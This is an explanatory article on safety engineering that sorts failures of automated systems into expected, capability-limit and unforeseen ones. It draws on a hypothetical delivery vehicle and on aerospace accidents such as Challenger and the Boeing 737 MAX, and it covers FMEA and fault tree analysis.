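# Expected failures, exceeded capabilities and unforeseen failures in automated systems

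## What counts as a failure, and the three classes

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out all or part of a task without a person directing each step. Examples include lifts, autopilots, the software that spreads web traffic over data centres, and AI agents that run errands for a user. All of them fail now and then, and how well safety engineers can prepare depends on what they know beforehand. For an expected failure, such as a part that they know will break sooner or later, they can fit a spare. Preparation is harder for a capability-limit failure, where they know about a difficult condition but wrongly believe that the system can handle it. It is hardest for an unforeseen failure, where something happens that nobody had thought of.

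### Fault, error, failure and hazard

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions in computing. A system is anything that interacts with other things across a boundary, and its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what people judge to be the cause.

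Suppose a driverless delivery vehicle with a hairline crack in its camera's power supply is approaching a pedestrian crossing. The crack is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as current still flows. When the crack opens, the camera loses power, and the memory that should hold the latest picture of the road holds an old one, which is an error. If the braking software relies on that picture, the vehicle does not slow down, which is a failure. The same chain links one level of a system to the next, because the failure of the power supply is a fault in the camera, and the failure of the camera is a fault in the vehicle. The chain can stop before the vehicle fails if a second camera supplies the missing picture, or if a new frame overwrites the old one before the software uses it.

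Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by its specification. A vehicle can therefore comply with every line of its specification and still fail, if the specification was wrong or incomplete. They accept that failures defined this way can be "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise one only by its consequences. *The AADL Error Library* (Procter and Feiler, 2018), a catalogue of error types for models of system architecture, uses a narrower definition derived from an IEEE standard. It defines a failure as the end of a product's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform "within previously specified limits". By that definition, a camera that could never pick out a pedestrian against a low sun has arguably not failed if nobody had specified a limit for it. The wider definition suits safety work better, because the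 pedestrian is in the same danger whether or not a limit was specified.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The vehicle rolling towards the crossing with no usable view of the road is a hazard even when the crossing is empty. Hazards and failures do not always occur together. A delivery vehicle that stops for no reason in a quiet side street has failed, but it has put hardly anyone at risk.

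### Three failures at one crossing

The following cases are invented, and the vehicle is the same in each.

In one, the camera fails. The designers had listed the loss of a camera as something that would happen some day, and they had planned a response. A monitor, which is a component that watches the system while it runs, detects that no new frames are arriving, and the vehicle brakes to a stop using its radar, so the parcel arrives late. This is an expected failure, meaning that somebody described its mechanism in advance and planned a response. It remains an expected failure even if the response goes wrong, for instance because the radar has lost power too.

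On another day the camera works perfectly, but the sun is low behind the crossing. Glare washes out the outline of a woman stepping off the kerb, the software classifies the road as clear, and the vehicle drives on. The developer's engineers knew about low sun and had tested the camera in it, but they concluded from too few runs that detection was good enough. This is a capability-limit failure, in which every part performs as its makers specified, but a known kind of task or condition exceeds what the system can do, contrary to what its makers assumed. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, one could still call the mistaken assumption a human-made development fault, but a mechanic would not find it by inspecting the vehicle.

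In the last case two people carry a large wardrobe mirror over the crossing. The camera image shows a stretch of empty road, reflected. The vehicle also has a laser scanner, and its pulses glance off the glass and do not come back. Two sensors that the developer had counted on to cover for each other go wrong together, and no analysis contains anything like it. An unforeseen failure is one whose mechanism or triggering combination appeared in no analysis made before it happened. (The example has an obvious flaw, in that anyone who reads it has now foreseen it.)

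The hardest classes to tell apart are capability-limit and unforeseen failures. The distinction depends on the analyses done beforehand. A failure is a capability-limit failure if those analyses included the condition but someone overestimated how well the system would perform in it. It is unforeseen if no analysis included the condition or combination of conditions that caused it. For example, a developer may have studied low sun and wet roads separately without considering that a wet road also reflects glare up into the lens from below. A failure caused by this double glare is unforeseen, even though each condition had been analysed.

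The rule's weakness is that it depends on how detailed the entries are. An entry such as "poor visibility" can be read to cover almost everything, while no entry will describe the exact glare and dark coat in a particular incident. A sensible criterion is whether an engineer could have built a test or planned a response from the entry. "Low sun ahead, pedestrian entering from the side" is specific enough for that, but "poor visibility" is not.

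The same physical cause can also produce failures of different classes. If the developer had correctly measured the camera's miss rate in low sun and programmed the vehicle to approach crossings very slowly in those conditions, a missed pedestrian would be an expected failure, even though the glare and the camera are the same.

### Whose knowledge, and at what date

The class a failure belongs to depends on whose knowledge is used to judge it. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. Its types of black swan include unknown unknowns and "unknown knowns", which other people knew about but the surprised party did not. *From regular threats to unexampled events* (Hollnagel, 2008) contrasts two quotations. In September 2005 the US Secretary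 of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, said of Hurricane Katrina that the combination of catastrophes had "exceeded the foresight of the planners". In June 2002 the *Times-Picayune* had printed a five-part series that opened with the premise that a direct hit on south Louisiana by a major hurricane was only a matter of time.

A failure can be unforeseen by the developer but familiar to a competitor, a regulator or the local newspaper. Under the strict definition, a failure is unforeseen only if nobody's analysis identified it. In practice, people mostly work from the developer's own files, so the accurate label is "unforeseen by the developer", with a separate check on whether others knew. The remedy is to read more widely if others knew, but if nobody did, the system needs protection that doesn't rely on a description of the event.

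A failure's class also depends on when it happens. Suppose the collision with the mirror happens in March. Investigators describe it, and the developer adds mirrors to its test scenarios and releases new software that it believes can handle them. If the vehicle hits another mirror in October, that is a capability-limit failure. If the developer had instead programmed the vehicle to stop whenever the scanner gets no return from a stretch of road that should give one, a mirror that blinds both sensors in October would be an expected failure.

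Aven describes another type of black swan that does not fit easily into the three classes: an event that analysts considered but dismissed because they judged its probability negligible. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, Epstein's essay on probabilistic risk assessment (calculating the odds of accident scenarios), also counts such events as "unexampled", along with events nobody ever thought of and surprising combinations of ordinary circumstances. Under the border rule, a dismissed event cannot be unforeseen, because it appeared in an analysis. If a part broke, it is not a capability-limit failure either. It is closest to an expected failure, although nobody planned a response, because analysts had described the mechanism and their mistake was a probability estimate that can be corrected.

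Procter and Feiler prefer to classify failures by effect rather than by cause. They cite earlier work by Walter and Suri, who found that schemes based on causes can put the same fault in different classes in different systems. Procter and Feiler add that the set of causes is essentially unbounded, while the set of observable effects, at a given level of detail, is not. Classes based on knowledge are open to the same objection, perhaps more so. At the crossing, the brake command can be missing, late, too weak or unneeded, whether the cause is a dead camera, a low sun or a mirror. A list of effects is often the better tool for designing protection, but it doesn't show which preparation was lacking. For that, one needs to look at the state of knowledge.

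### Uncertainty as the source of the division

The engineering scheme most similar to the three classes appears in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023). They find the chain of fault, error and failure ambiguous for automated driving, where a vehicle can be dangerous because of limited performance without any malfunction. (Road-vehicle standards make a similar distinction, with ISO 26262 covering malfunctions and ISO 21448 covering hazards that arise without one.) Gansch and Adee argue that the root cause is a lack of knowledge, which they divide according to what is wrong with the developers' model of the world.

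Their illustration is a universe of two planets. Someone who only records where the planets have been can give the probability of finding one in a certain region, but not its exact position at a given moment. This remaining randomness is aleatory uncertainty, which no amount of data can remove for a given model. Epistemic uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, such as when the observer has too few sightings to estimate the probabilities accurately or has treated lumpy planets as perfect points. More observation or a finer model reduces it. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the model leaves out something relevant altogether, such as a third planet that makes the other two move in a way neither model allows.

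They apply this to a camera that sorts objects into cars and pedestrians, using illustrative numbers. The vehicle meets cars with probability 0.6, pedestrians with probability 0.3 and objects of an unknown kind with probability 0.1. This spread of probabilities is the aleatory part. When a pedestrian is present, the camera reports a pedestrian with probability 0.9, a car with probability 0.005 and nothing with probability 0.045. The remaining 0.05 is assigned to a combined entry, "car/pedestrian", which the camera never outputs. It represents the analysts' ignorance of how well the classifier works. The true rate of correct detection therefore lies between 0.90 and 0.95, and testing can narrow the range. The unknown objects represent the ontological part. When the vehicle meets one, the camera reports nothing with probability 0.7.

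In Gansch and Adee's example, unknown objects contribute 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to the probability of a "nothing there" report, and cars and pedestrians together contribute 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.0405. Unknown objects therefore make up a tenth of the objects but account for about 63 per cent of the false "nothing there" reports, a result that Gansch and Adee do not draw themselves. (The published row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9 instead of 1, but the share does not fall below that figure wherever the missing tenth belongs.) The 0.1 is a stated belief, not a measurement, so the example shows how to include ignorance in a calculation but not how large that ignorance is.

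For countermeasures they borrow four headings that Avižienis and colleagues had set up for faults and refill them for uncertainty.

| Means | Against faults | Against uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Design rules and programming methods that keep faults out | Simple architectures; a narrower operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the maker declares the system fit to work |
| Removal | Finding and correcting faults, before and during use | Safety analysis that includes unknowns; observation in the field and updates after release |
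| Tolerance | Detecting errors and recovering before they cause a failure | Sensors with overlapping views; components that output their own uncertainty |
| Forecasting | Estimating how many faults remain and what they would do | Estimating the remaining uncertainty before deciding on release |

On the unknown part, they write that a system needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios, but later that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. They write that removing this uncertainty during use works better. Both statements about tolerance can be true of the vehicle at the crossing. A laser scanner will detect some strange objects that the camera misses, but neither sensor detects the mirror, and the developer learns of that problem only once the vehicle is on the road.

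Expected failures correspond roughly to aleatory uncertainty, capability-limit failures to epistemic uncertainty, and unforeseen failures to ontological uncertainty, but the match is imperfect. Engineers may be unsure how often a new camera breaks, which is epistemic uncertainty about an expected failure. Epistemic uncertainty, as Gansch and Adee describe it, includes being aware of what one doesn't know, whereas the developer in the low-sun case was confident and wrong. And the double glare from a wet road involves a connection between known things that nobody had noticed, not an unknown kind of object.

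The borders between these kinds of uncertainty are disputed. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as the modeller's choice, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls the distinction "not crucial" because probability theory can combine both kinds in one estimate of risk. That is fair for those two kinds, but it does not help with ontological uncertainty, where there is no variable to attach a probability to unless someone adds a catch-all like the "unknown" entry above. Gansch and Adee admit that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is also blurred. Their rule of thumb is that an inaccurate model is an epistemic problem and an incorrect one is ontological, with the observer's surprise as a guide. Surprise is unreliable evidence after an accident, when everyone has reasons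 to feel it, and a rule that refers to written analyses is easier to check.

### Westrum's threats

An older typology comes from the study of organisations. In 2006, the sociologist Ron Westrum proposed sorting threats by how expected they are. Paries and Somvang (2017) describe his categories in detail in *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator. Regular threats occur often enough for an organisation to develop a standard response. Irregular threats are one-off events. Each is improbable, but there are too many kinds to prepare for them all, so people have to improvise, as they did when an explosion on board Apollo 13 nearly turned the Moon mission into a disaster. Unexampled events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, lie outside the collective experience of the people responding, so they must first work out what sort of situation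 they are in.

Regular threats match expected failures fairly well, except that Westrum requires regular threats to be frequent. A failure that a designer has planned for in detail is expected even if it has never happened before. Unexampled events are all unforeseen, but many unforeseen failures, such as the wardrobe mirror, are too minor and ordinary to count as unexampled.

The two schemes differ in their middle class. Westrum's irregular threats are rare and, as Hollnagel notes, imaginable, but preparing a response to each would cost too much. Low sun occurs on every clear day and is not expensive to prepare for. The developer's problem was a false belief about its own camera. Westrum classifies threats by what the people facing them can do about them, so his scheme has no separate category for a system that performs worse than its makers believe. Paries's 2012 division comes closer,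 separating ignorance of when a known thing will happen, why it happens, and what can happen at all. The dead camera fits the first category and the mirror fits the third. The low-sun case fits the second only in part, since the developer understood glare well enough but misjudged its strength.

Some evidence suggests that whether a failure was planned for matters a good deal once people have to act. Paries and Somvang cite a 2005 NASA report on a review of incidents that aviation staff had reported voluntarily. Flight crews handled over 86 per cent of "textbook" emergencies (those with a checklist) well, but only about 7 per cent of the others. Voluntary reports are not a random sample, and emergencies without a checklist may be harder, but the gap is very large. The comparison does not separate capability-limit failures from unforeseen ones, because a checklist may be missing either because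 nobody imagined the emergency or because somebody did and thought the aircraft could handle it.

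## Sorting real accidents into the three classes

To classify a real accident, an investigator can turn the border rule into four questions. Had anyone documented the mechanism specifically enough to build a test from it? Had anyone planned a response? Did the developer believe the system could cope with the condition? Who knew about it, at the developer or elsewhere?

A failure was unforeseen if nobody had written down its mechanism beforehand. If someone had, the class depends on whether a part broke. If one did, it was an expected failure, even if the preparations were poor. If nothing broke but the developer had overestimated the system, it was a capability-limit failure.

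*Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), a NASA catalogue of cases in which software behaved unexpectedly, includes some incidents that are good practice for sorting. In 2007 a squadron of F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on its first overseas deployment, and the aircraft's computers crashed. The pilots had to follow their tankers back to Hawaii by sight. This failure was unforeseen unless some earlier document mentioned the date line, even though the problem looks obvious now.

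In 2015 a SpaceX rocket carrying a Dragon capsule failed during launch. The capsule might have survived if it had opened its parachutes, but its software did not allow that command at that stage of the flight. The case belongs with the expected failures because rockets fail often enough that somebody must have analysed the event, but SpaceX had not prepared a response for the capsule.

An outage at Amazon Web Services in 2020 is harder to classify. Amazon was adding capacity to its Kinesis service when it reached the operating system's limit on threads, the strands of work that a computer runs in parallel. Nothing had broken, but servers shed their load onto others and the problem spread. This was a capability-limit failure if Amazon's engineers knew about the limit and thought they were well below it, and an unforeseen failure if nobody had considered the limit. Prokop's entry, like most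 short accounts of accidents, describes what happened but not what the developer had written down beforehand, which determines the class.

### Challenger and Columbia

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, and struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and punctured the front edge of a wing, and hot plasma entered through the hole.

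Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, class the Challenger and Columbia accident scenarios as underappreciated rather than unknown. Before the accidents, people at NASA knew that O-rings could fail at low temperatures and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated these risks, partly because earlier flights had gone well and partly because they had not properly validated their models. The real risk before Challenger's last flight was, by a later reconstruction, about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have given.

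Benjamin and colleagues also explain why testing had not corrected the mistake. In both accidents, parts that had little to do with each other by design interacted. Testing a booster seal on its own does not show what a leak will do to the fuel tank next to it. Launching the complete vehicle might show this, but nobody can afford the number of launches needed to confirm that such a failure is rare.

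Under the four questions, neither loss was an unforeseen failure. Which of the other two classes they belong to depends on the level examined. At the level of the whole vehicle, a seal failed and a wing panel broke, which would make both accidents expected failures with poor preparation. At the level of the seal, there need not have been any defect before launch. The weather was colder than the seal could tolerate, and those who approved the launch had believed otherwise. It is more useful to examine the level at which somebody held the mistaken belief, because a test there could have corrected it. On that reading, both are capability-limit failures, since NASA overestimated how well the seal would work in the cold and how well the wing would withstand a foam strike.

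Columbia's history also has an unforeseen element. Some years before the accident, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam because of a federal directive, and the number of debris strikes on the orbiter rose. Debris strikes were a known problem, but apparently nobody had foreseen that this change would make them more frequent.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, attributes the Challenger loss partly to flawed decisions, poor problem reporting, a lack of trend analysis and a "silent" safety programme. Such weaknesses make it harder to say who knew of a danger, because a warning can be on file without the people who approve a launch having read it. The warning still counts as known under the border rule. That is reasonable for choosing a class, but the remedy in such a case is better communication rather than more analysis.

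### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new automatic function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the aircraft seemed close to a stall, in which the wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift. As van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, MCAS acted when the measured angle between wing and airflow was above a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then moved the trim, which sets the aircraft's resting pitch, nose-down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the three conditions held. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle.

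Boeing's designers and test pilots had considered that MCAS might fail. They expected pilots to treat the failure as a runaway trim, for which the checklists already had a procedure. This was nominally an expected failure, because they had described the mechanism and planned a response.

In the air, however, the sensor read too high from the start, and the aircraft also used its reading to correct other instruments. The captain's display showed an altitude more than 200 feet too low and an airspeed 13 knots too low. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off, as did warnings about low airspeed and the feel of the controls. By the time MCAS began to push the nose down, the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems and choose among several checklists.

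The crew's capability fell short. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway trim and counter it, which may well have been true of a crew facing a single problem. An investigator who treats the aircraft and its pilots as one system would therefore call these accidents capability-limit failures, set off by an expected fault. The planned response was specific enough for Boeing to test by putting crews in a simulator, failing the sensor and letting every instrument that depended on it go wrong as well. That is a reason not to class the accidents as unforeseen, like the double glare off a wet road, even if no analysis contained the combination of MCAS with all the other alarms.

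Prokop nevertheless codes the accidents as an "unknown-unknown", her label for incidents that the developer could not reasonably have known about in advance. This is hard to defend, because sensors fail routinely and the aircraft carried a second angle sensor. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors' readings and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

Several writers have tried to explain why the crews could do less than Boeing assumed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, names two causes: the failed sensor and Boeing's failure to draw attention to the new automation and its behavior. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the raw sensor signal, which the pilots' instruments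 did not show. That person would have seen it indicate a stall while the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally, and would have concluded that the sensor was broken. A crew's capability in an emergency thus depends partly on what the manufacturer displays and teaches.

### Sorting by mechanism instead

In 2023 and 2024, researchers who study how people work with automation debated a different way of sorting failures. Skraaning and Jamieson had started the debate with a taxonomy. According to Cooke, they found one common definition of automation failure too narrow, because it covers only failures of the automation itself, and another too broad, because it covers any misconception people have about automation.

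Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy, as van Paassen and colleagues summarise it, has three main categories. Elementary failures are isolated failures of the automation or its components. Systemic failures arise from interactions among equipment, logic and functions, for example when automation that works as designed receives false data from a broken part elsewhere. The third category covers breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation. Skraaning and Jamieson group human and organisational slips separately from failures caused by automation.

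Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, objected that this taxonomy mixes causes with effects. A pilot may misunderstand the automation because of poor training, which the taxonomy lists as an organisational slip, or because the automation is needlessly complicated, which it lists as a breakdown in interaction. Switching a function on by accident can cause a crash, but it can also result from a badly designed control panel. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a taxonomy is for grouping things, and that they had made theirs to help researchers design realistic experiments, not to model causes. Their reply is fair for that purpose, but an investigator who wants to know which preparation was missing has to trace the causes, and overlapping categories make that harder.

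Endsley also saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different categories of failure. An experiment by Cooke and her colleagues tested something similar, although it compared only two kinds of failure. Teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, and one member of each team was an actor playing an autonomous system. When a display of location data failed, the two real participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed autonomous system misunderstood them, they could succeed only by repeating the request until it complied, and many teams gave up on the photograph. Some participants assumed that the mistake was their own because the machine should know the task better. In that setting at least, people coped very differently depending on what they believed had failed.

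Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worries that the label given to an accident affects what people investigate. "Automation failure" leads them to inspect the technology, and "human performance challenges" leads them to inspect the operators and their training, while the organisation and its regulators may escape scrutiny. She also asks who gets to decide that automation is "overly complex". She suggests allowing several labels for one case, so that the people responsible for each part have to meet and solve the problem together. The 737 MAX supports her suggestion, because it needed both the better sensor arrangement that the label "expected fault" suggests and the better displays and training that "capability limit of the crew" suggests.

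van Paassen and colleagues propose an alternative based on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who divided human behaviour into practised skills, if-then rules and reasoning from knowledge. They apply the first two levels to automation. A broken sensor or motor resembles a slip in a practised skill, and a programmed action that occurs in the wrong situation resembles the misuse of a rule. With two further classes for failures that involve people or several functions at once, this gives four. The last column of the table relates them to the classes used here.

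| Class | What goes wrong | Example | Likely class by prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, actuator, computer or power supply fails | A worn-out motor | Expected |
| Design | The equipment works as programmed, but the designers misjudged the situation or the user's goal | A cockpit door that opens by design when cabin pressure drops, and jams a lavatory door | Capability-limit if they had considered the situation, otherwise unforeseen |
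| Coordination | People cannot see, understand or override what the automation is doing | A car brakes for no reason, and the driver has no quick way to stop it | Often capability-limit, with the driver's ability overrated |
| Systemic | Several automatic functions interfere with each other or fail together | Turkish Airlines, 2009: the autothrottle cut power while the autopilot held the flight path, until the aircraft stalled | Unforeseen if nobody had analysed the functions together |

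The row for design failures shows the main difference between the two approaches. Van Paassen and colleagues put every wrongly predicted situation in one class, because the automation behaves the same way whether its designers misjudged the situation or never thought of it. This is convenient for a designer reviewing a new system, but someone deciding whether to spend money on more tests or on protection against surprises needs to distinguish the two cases.

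A single accident can also combine classes. In 2008 an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 pitched down without a command, seriously injuring a crew member and eleven passengers. One of its three air-data units was sending spikes of false data without marking them as invalid. Van Paassen and colleagues describe the event as a basic failure combined with a flaw in an algorithm's design. Prokop classifies it as an unknown-unknown. That label is easier to accept here than for the 737 MAX, because the designers had never considered such spikes and investigators found a previously unknown limitation.

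### What the counts show

The largest published set of records from a single robot comes from Sentry, an underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea on its own for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed reports on 445 of its dives. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to read the short narratives that Sentry's operators write after each dive and classify what had gone wrong. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 classifications (68 per cent), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

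Of 445 dives, 253 had no problems. In 168 the vehicle departed from the plan but completed its mission, and in 24 it had to abort. At least one failure event therefore occurred in 192 dives, or 43.1 per cent, although only 5.4 per cent of missions failed. Hardware, software, the environment and human error all contributed substantially, and none caused a majority of the failures.

Thierauf and Scheutz count any departure from the dive plan as a failure event, including a change of route because of bad weather or a survey cut short because time ran out. Sentry's operators had surely expected both to happen now and then, so the 43 per cent is not the share of failures that fell outside the planned set. The researchers mention an earlier scheme that separates predictable disturbances from unpredictable ones, but did not code the dives that way, so nobody can derive the shares of foreseen and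 unforeseen failures from their results.

Such coding would require knowing what the operators had anticipated, as Sentry's dive 510 shows. The operators had attached a methane sensor to Sentry's recovery hook, and its lopsided drag made the vehicle hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry reached all the planned altitudes but wandered off its survey lines. The dive report does not record whether anyone had considered the drag beforehand. The operators limited later surveys to 0.6 metres per second, so for those dives the drag was a known limit with a planned response.

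Prokop's catalogue includes a judgement about prior knowledge. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* describes the later version, which covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. About 90 per cent come from aerospace and the rest from medicine and commercial services. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could find with credible documentation, so the catalogue lists notable incidents and is not a random sample.

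Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented 22 of the 55 incidents, or 40 per cent. In nine of those 22, she judged that the project could not reasonably have known about the problem, given its time and money. These nine are the unknown-unknowns, and they make up 16 per cent of all the incidents. In the other 13, the software lacked something that its developers could have known they needed. The same nine cases made up about 20 per cent of the earlier version's list, which had only 47 incidents.

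Her test differs from the border rule in ways that can raise or lower the figure. She counts the date-line crash as knowable, although quite possibly nobody had written it down. On the other hand, her nine include the Gemini 3 spacecraft of 1965, which landed 84 kilometres short because engineers had estimated its lift wrongly. Since they had considered lift, this is closer to a capability-limit failure. At least two others arguably belong in that class too: the 737 MAX and the X-43A test aircraft, which was lost because of inaccurate analytical models. Each case that changes class moves the share by almost two percentage points.

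The selection of incidents matters even more. Prokop's teams looked for cases in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss, a serious disruption or a close call. If a watchdog timer restarts a stopped computer and the flight continues safely, nobody adds the event to such a catalogue. The 16 per cent is therefore a rough estimate of the share of unforeseen failures among software incidents that went badly enough to be remembered. Their share of all failures, including those that planned responses handled, is probably lower.

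The most familiar planned response, restarting software when it falls silent, would have resolved few of the incidents in the catalogue. The software produced wrong output in 85 per cent of them and fell silent, which a watchdog timer can detect, in only 15 per cent. Prokop estimates that a restart would have cleared the problem in 4 of the 55 cases.

### Hindsight

An investigator who already knows how an accident happened can nearly always find an earlier warning of it. Large projects produce many memos, test anomalies and minor concerns, and a few of them will resemble almost any accident. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's files hold 2,000 recorded concerns, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of resembling a warning of a given accident. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one concern resembles a warning is 1 − 0.998^2000, or about 98 per cent. This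 can happen even if the developer had no real insight into the accident.

Each such discovery moves a case out of the unforeseen class and into one of the others, so a team with more time to search can report a smaller share of unforeseen failures than another team. Prokop concedes that with unlimited resources a project could have known about every incident on her list, through more wind-tunnel tests, simulations or study of unlikely faults. Her question about reasonable effort is meant to correct for this, but she too answered it after the event, and she calls the category "highly subjective".

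Requiring an entry to be specific enough to build a test from removes much of the problem, because vague concerns no longer count. Challenger and Columbia meet even this stricter standard. For Challenger, the failure of O-rings in the cold names a part and a condition, and an engineer could quickly test a seal in a freezer. For Columbia, models for predicting foam damage to the wing's leading edge already existed, but Benjamin and colleagues note that nobody had validated them over the full range of flight conditions.

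For less clear cases, a blind review would be fairer than an ordinary search. Reviewers who do not know what happened would receive the project's files as they stood the day before the accident, and would list the failures the files describe and how serious each one appears. If the actual mechanism is on their list, the developer had foreseen it, even if it ranks below hundreds of other concerns. With a ranking that low, though, it would be unfair to blame the engineers for having worked on the others first.

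## Listing failures in advance with failure tables, fault trees and control analysis

A failure is expected only if somebody has described its mechanism beforehand. Engineers produce most of these descriptions with a few standard methods, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the system's parts or functions and works out what happens when each goes wrong. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works back to its causes. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst starts with the commands that control the system and looks for situations in which giving a command, or failing to give it, would be dangerous.

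### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA needs a description of the system, such as a parts list or a flowchart, and a team whose members know different parts of it. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the steps hospitals follow. The team maps the process and lists the ways each step can fail, with causes and effects. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team recommends actions for the failures with the highest numbers. The output is a table with one row per failure.

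Car makers can fill in the rows using a checklist from the industry's 2019 handbook. According to *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024), the handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Part of the table for the delivery vehicle at the pedestrian crossing might look like this, with invented scores.

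| Function | How it fails | Effect at the crossing | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera supplies pictures | Absent | Vehicle relies on radar | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Radar supplies distances | Absent | Vehicle relies on camera | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Brake slows the wheels | Partial | Vehicle stops too late | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

A team that goes through the parts one at a time is unlikely to miss a camera failure, but it can more easily miss combinations of failures. In the table above, the radar and camera back each other up, but no row covers the loss of both.

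Failure analysis also takes time that people may not have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 analyses over six months and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others.

### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

The three scores are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues illustrate the problem with two failures whose scores multiply to the same number.

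| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Product if severity rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and frequent | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| Serious and rare | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

If the team decides it underrated both severities by a point, the mild failure moves 40 points ahead of the other, which now scores 9 out of 10 for severity. This happens because a point of severity adds more to the total when the other scores are high.

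The resulting order can be wrong. On the hospital teams' scale, an occurrence score of 8 meant about once a month and a score of 9 meant once every three to four days, which is roughly nine times as often. Suppose one failure scores 5 for severity and 9 for occurrence, another scores 6 and 8, and both score 5 for detection. The products are 225 and 240, so the team deals with the rarer failure first. That order is right only if a failure that scores 6 for severity does about nine times as much harm as one that scores 5, and teams that fill in the table usually haven't decided that it does.

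The scores vary between people. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, staff individually scored 34 possible failures. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. If a team can estimate how often a failure happens and how much harm it does, it is better off multiplying those estimates in ordinary units. Otherwise, it could at least review every high-severity failure, whatever the product of its scores.

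### Fault tree analysis

To build a fault tree, the analyst needs a precisely stated accident or dangerous event, a description of the design and some failure rates. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram and writes its immediate causes below it, joined by an OR gate if any one of them is enough or an AND gate if they must all occur together. The analyst then does the same for each cause, until reaching events with known probabilities. The output is a list of the smallest combinations of events that produce the accident (its "minimal cut sets") and usually a probability.

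In this example, the top event is that the delivery vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian. The vehicle's laser scanner is left out to keep the tree small, and all the numbers are illustrative. The brake fails on 1 trip in 1,000,000. The camera and the radar each fail on 1 trip in 10,000, and either one is enough to detect a pedestrian, so both must fail before the vehicle can no longer detect one. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, whose inputs are brake failure and an AND gate for the two sensor failures.

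- Both sensors fail: 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100,000,000, or 0.01 in 1,000,000.
- The brake fails or both sensors fail: 1 + 0.01 = about 1.01 in 1,000,000. (Strictly, one should subtract the chance that both happen on the same trip, but it is too small to matter.)

Designers can use this calculation to compare possible changes. The brake accounts for 99 per cent of the total, so halving its failure rate would reduce the figure from 1.01 to 0.51, while a camera that failed a tenth as often would reduce it only to 1.001. The multiplication assumes that the sensors fail independently, and a common-cause failure, such as the loss of a shared power supply, would make the true figure higher.

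The tree also omits trips on which the brake and both sensors work but the software misclassifies the pedestrian. If that happened on 1 trip in 100,000 (another invented rate), the true total would be 11.01 in 1,000,000, about eleven times the tree's figure. An analyst who thought of misclassification could add a box for it, but someone who builds the tree by asking which parts can break has no particular reason to think of it.

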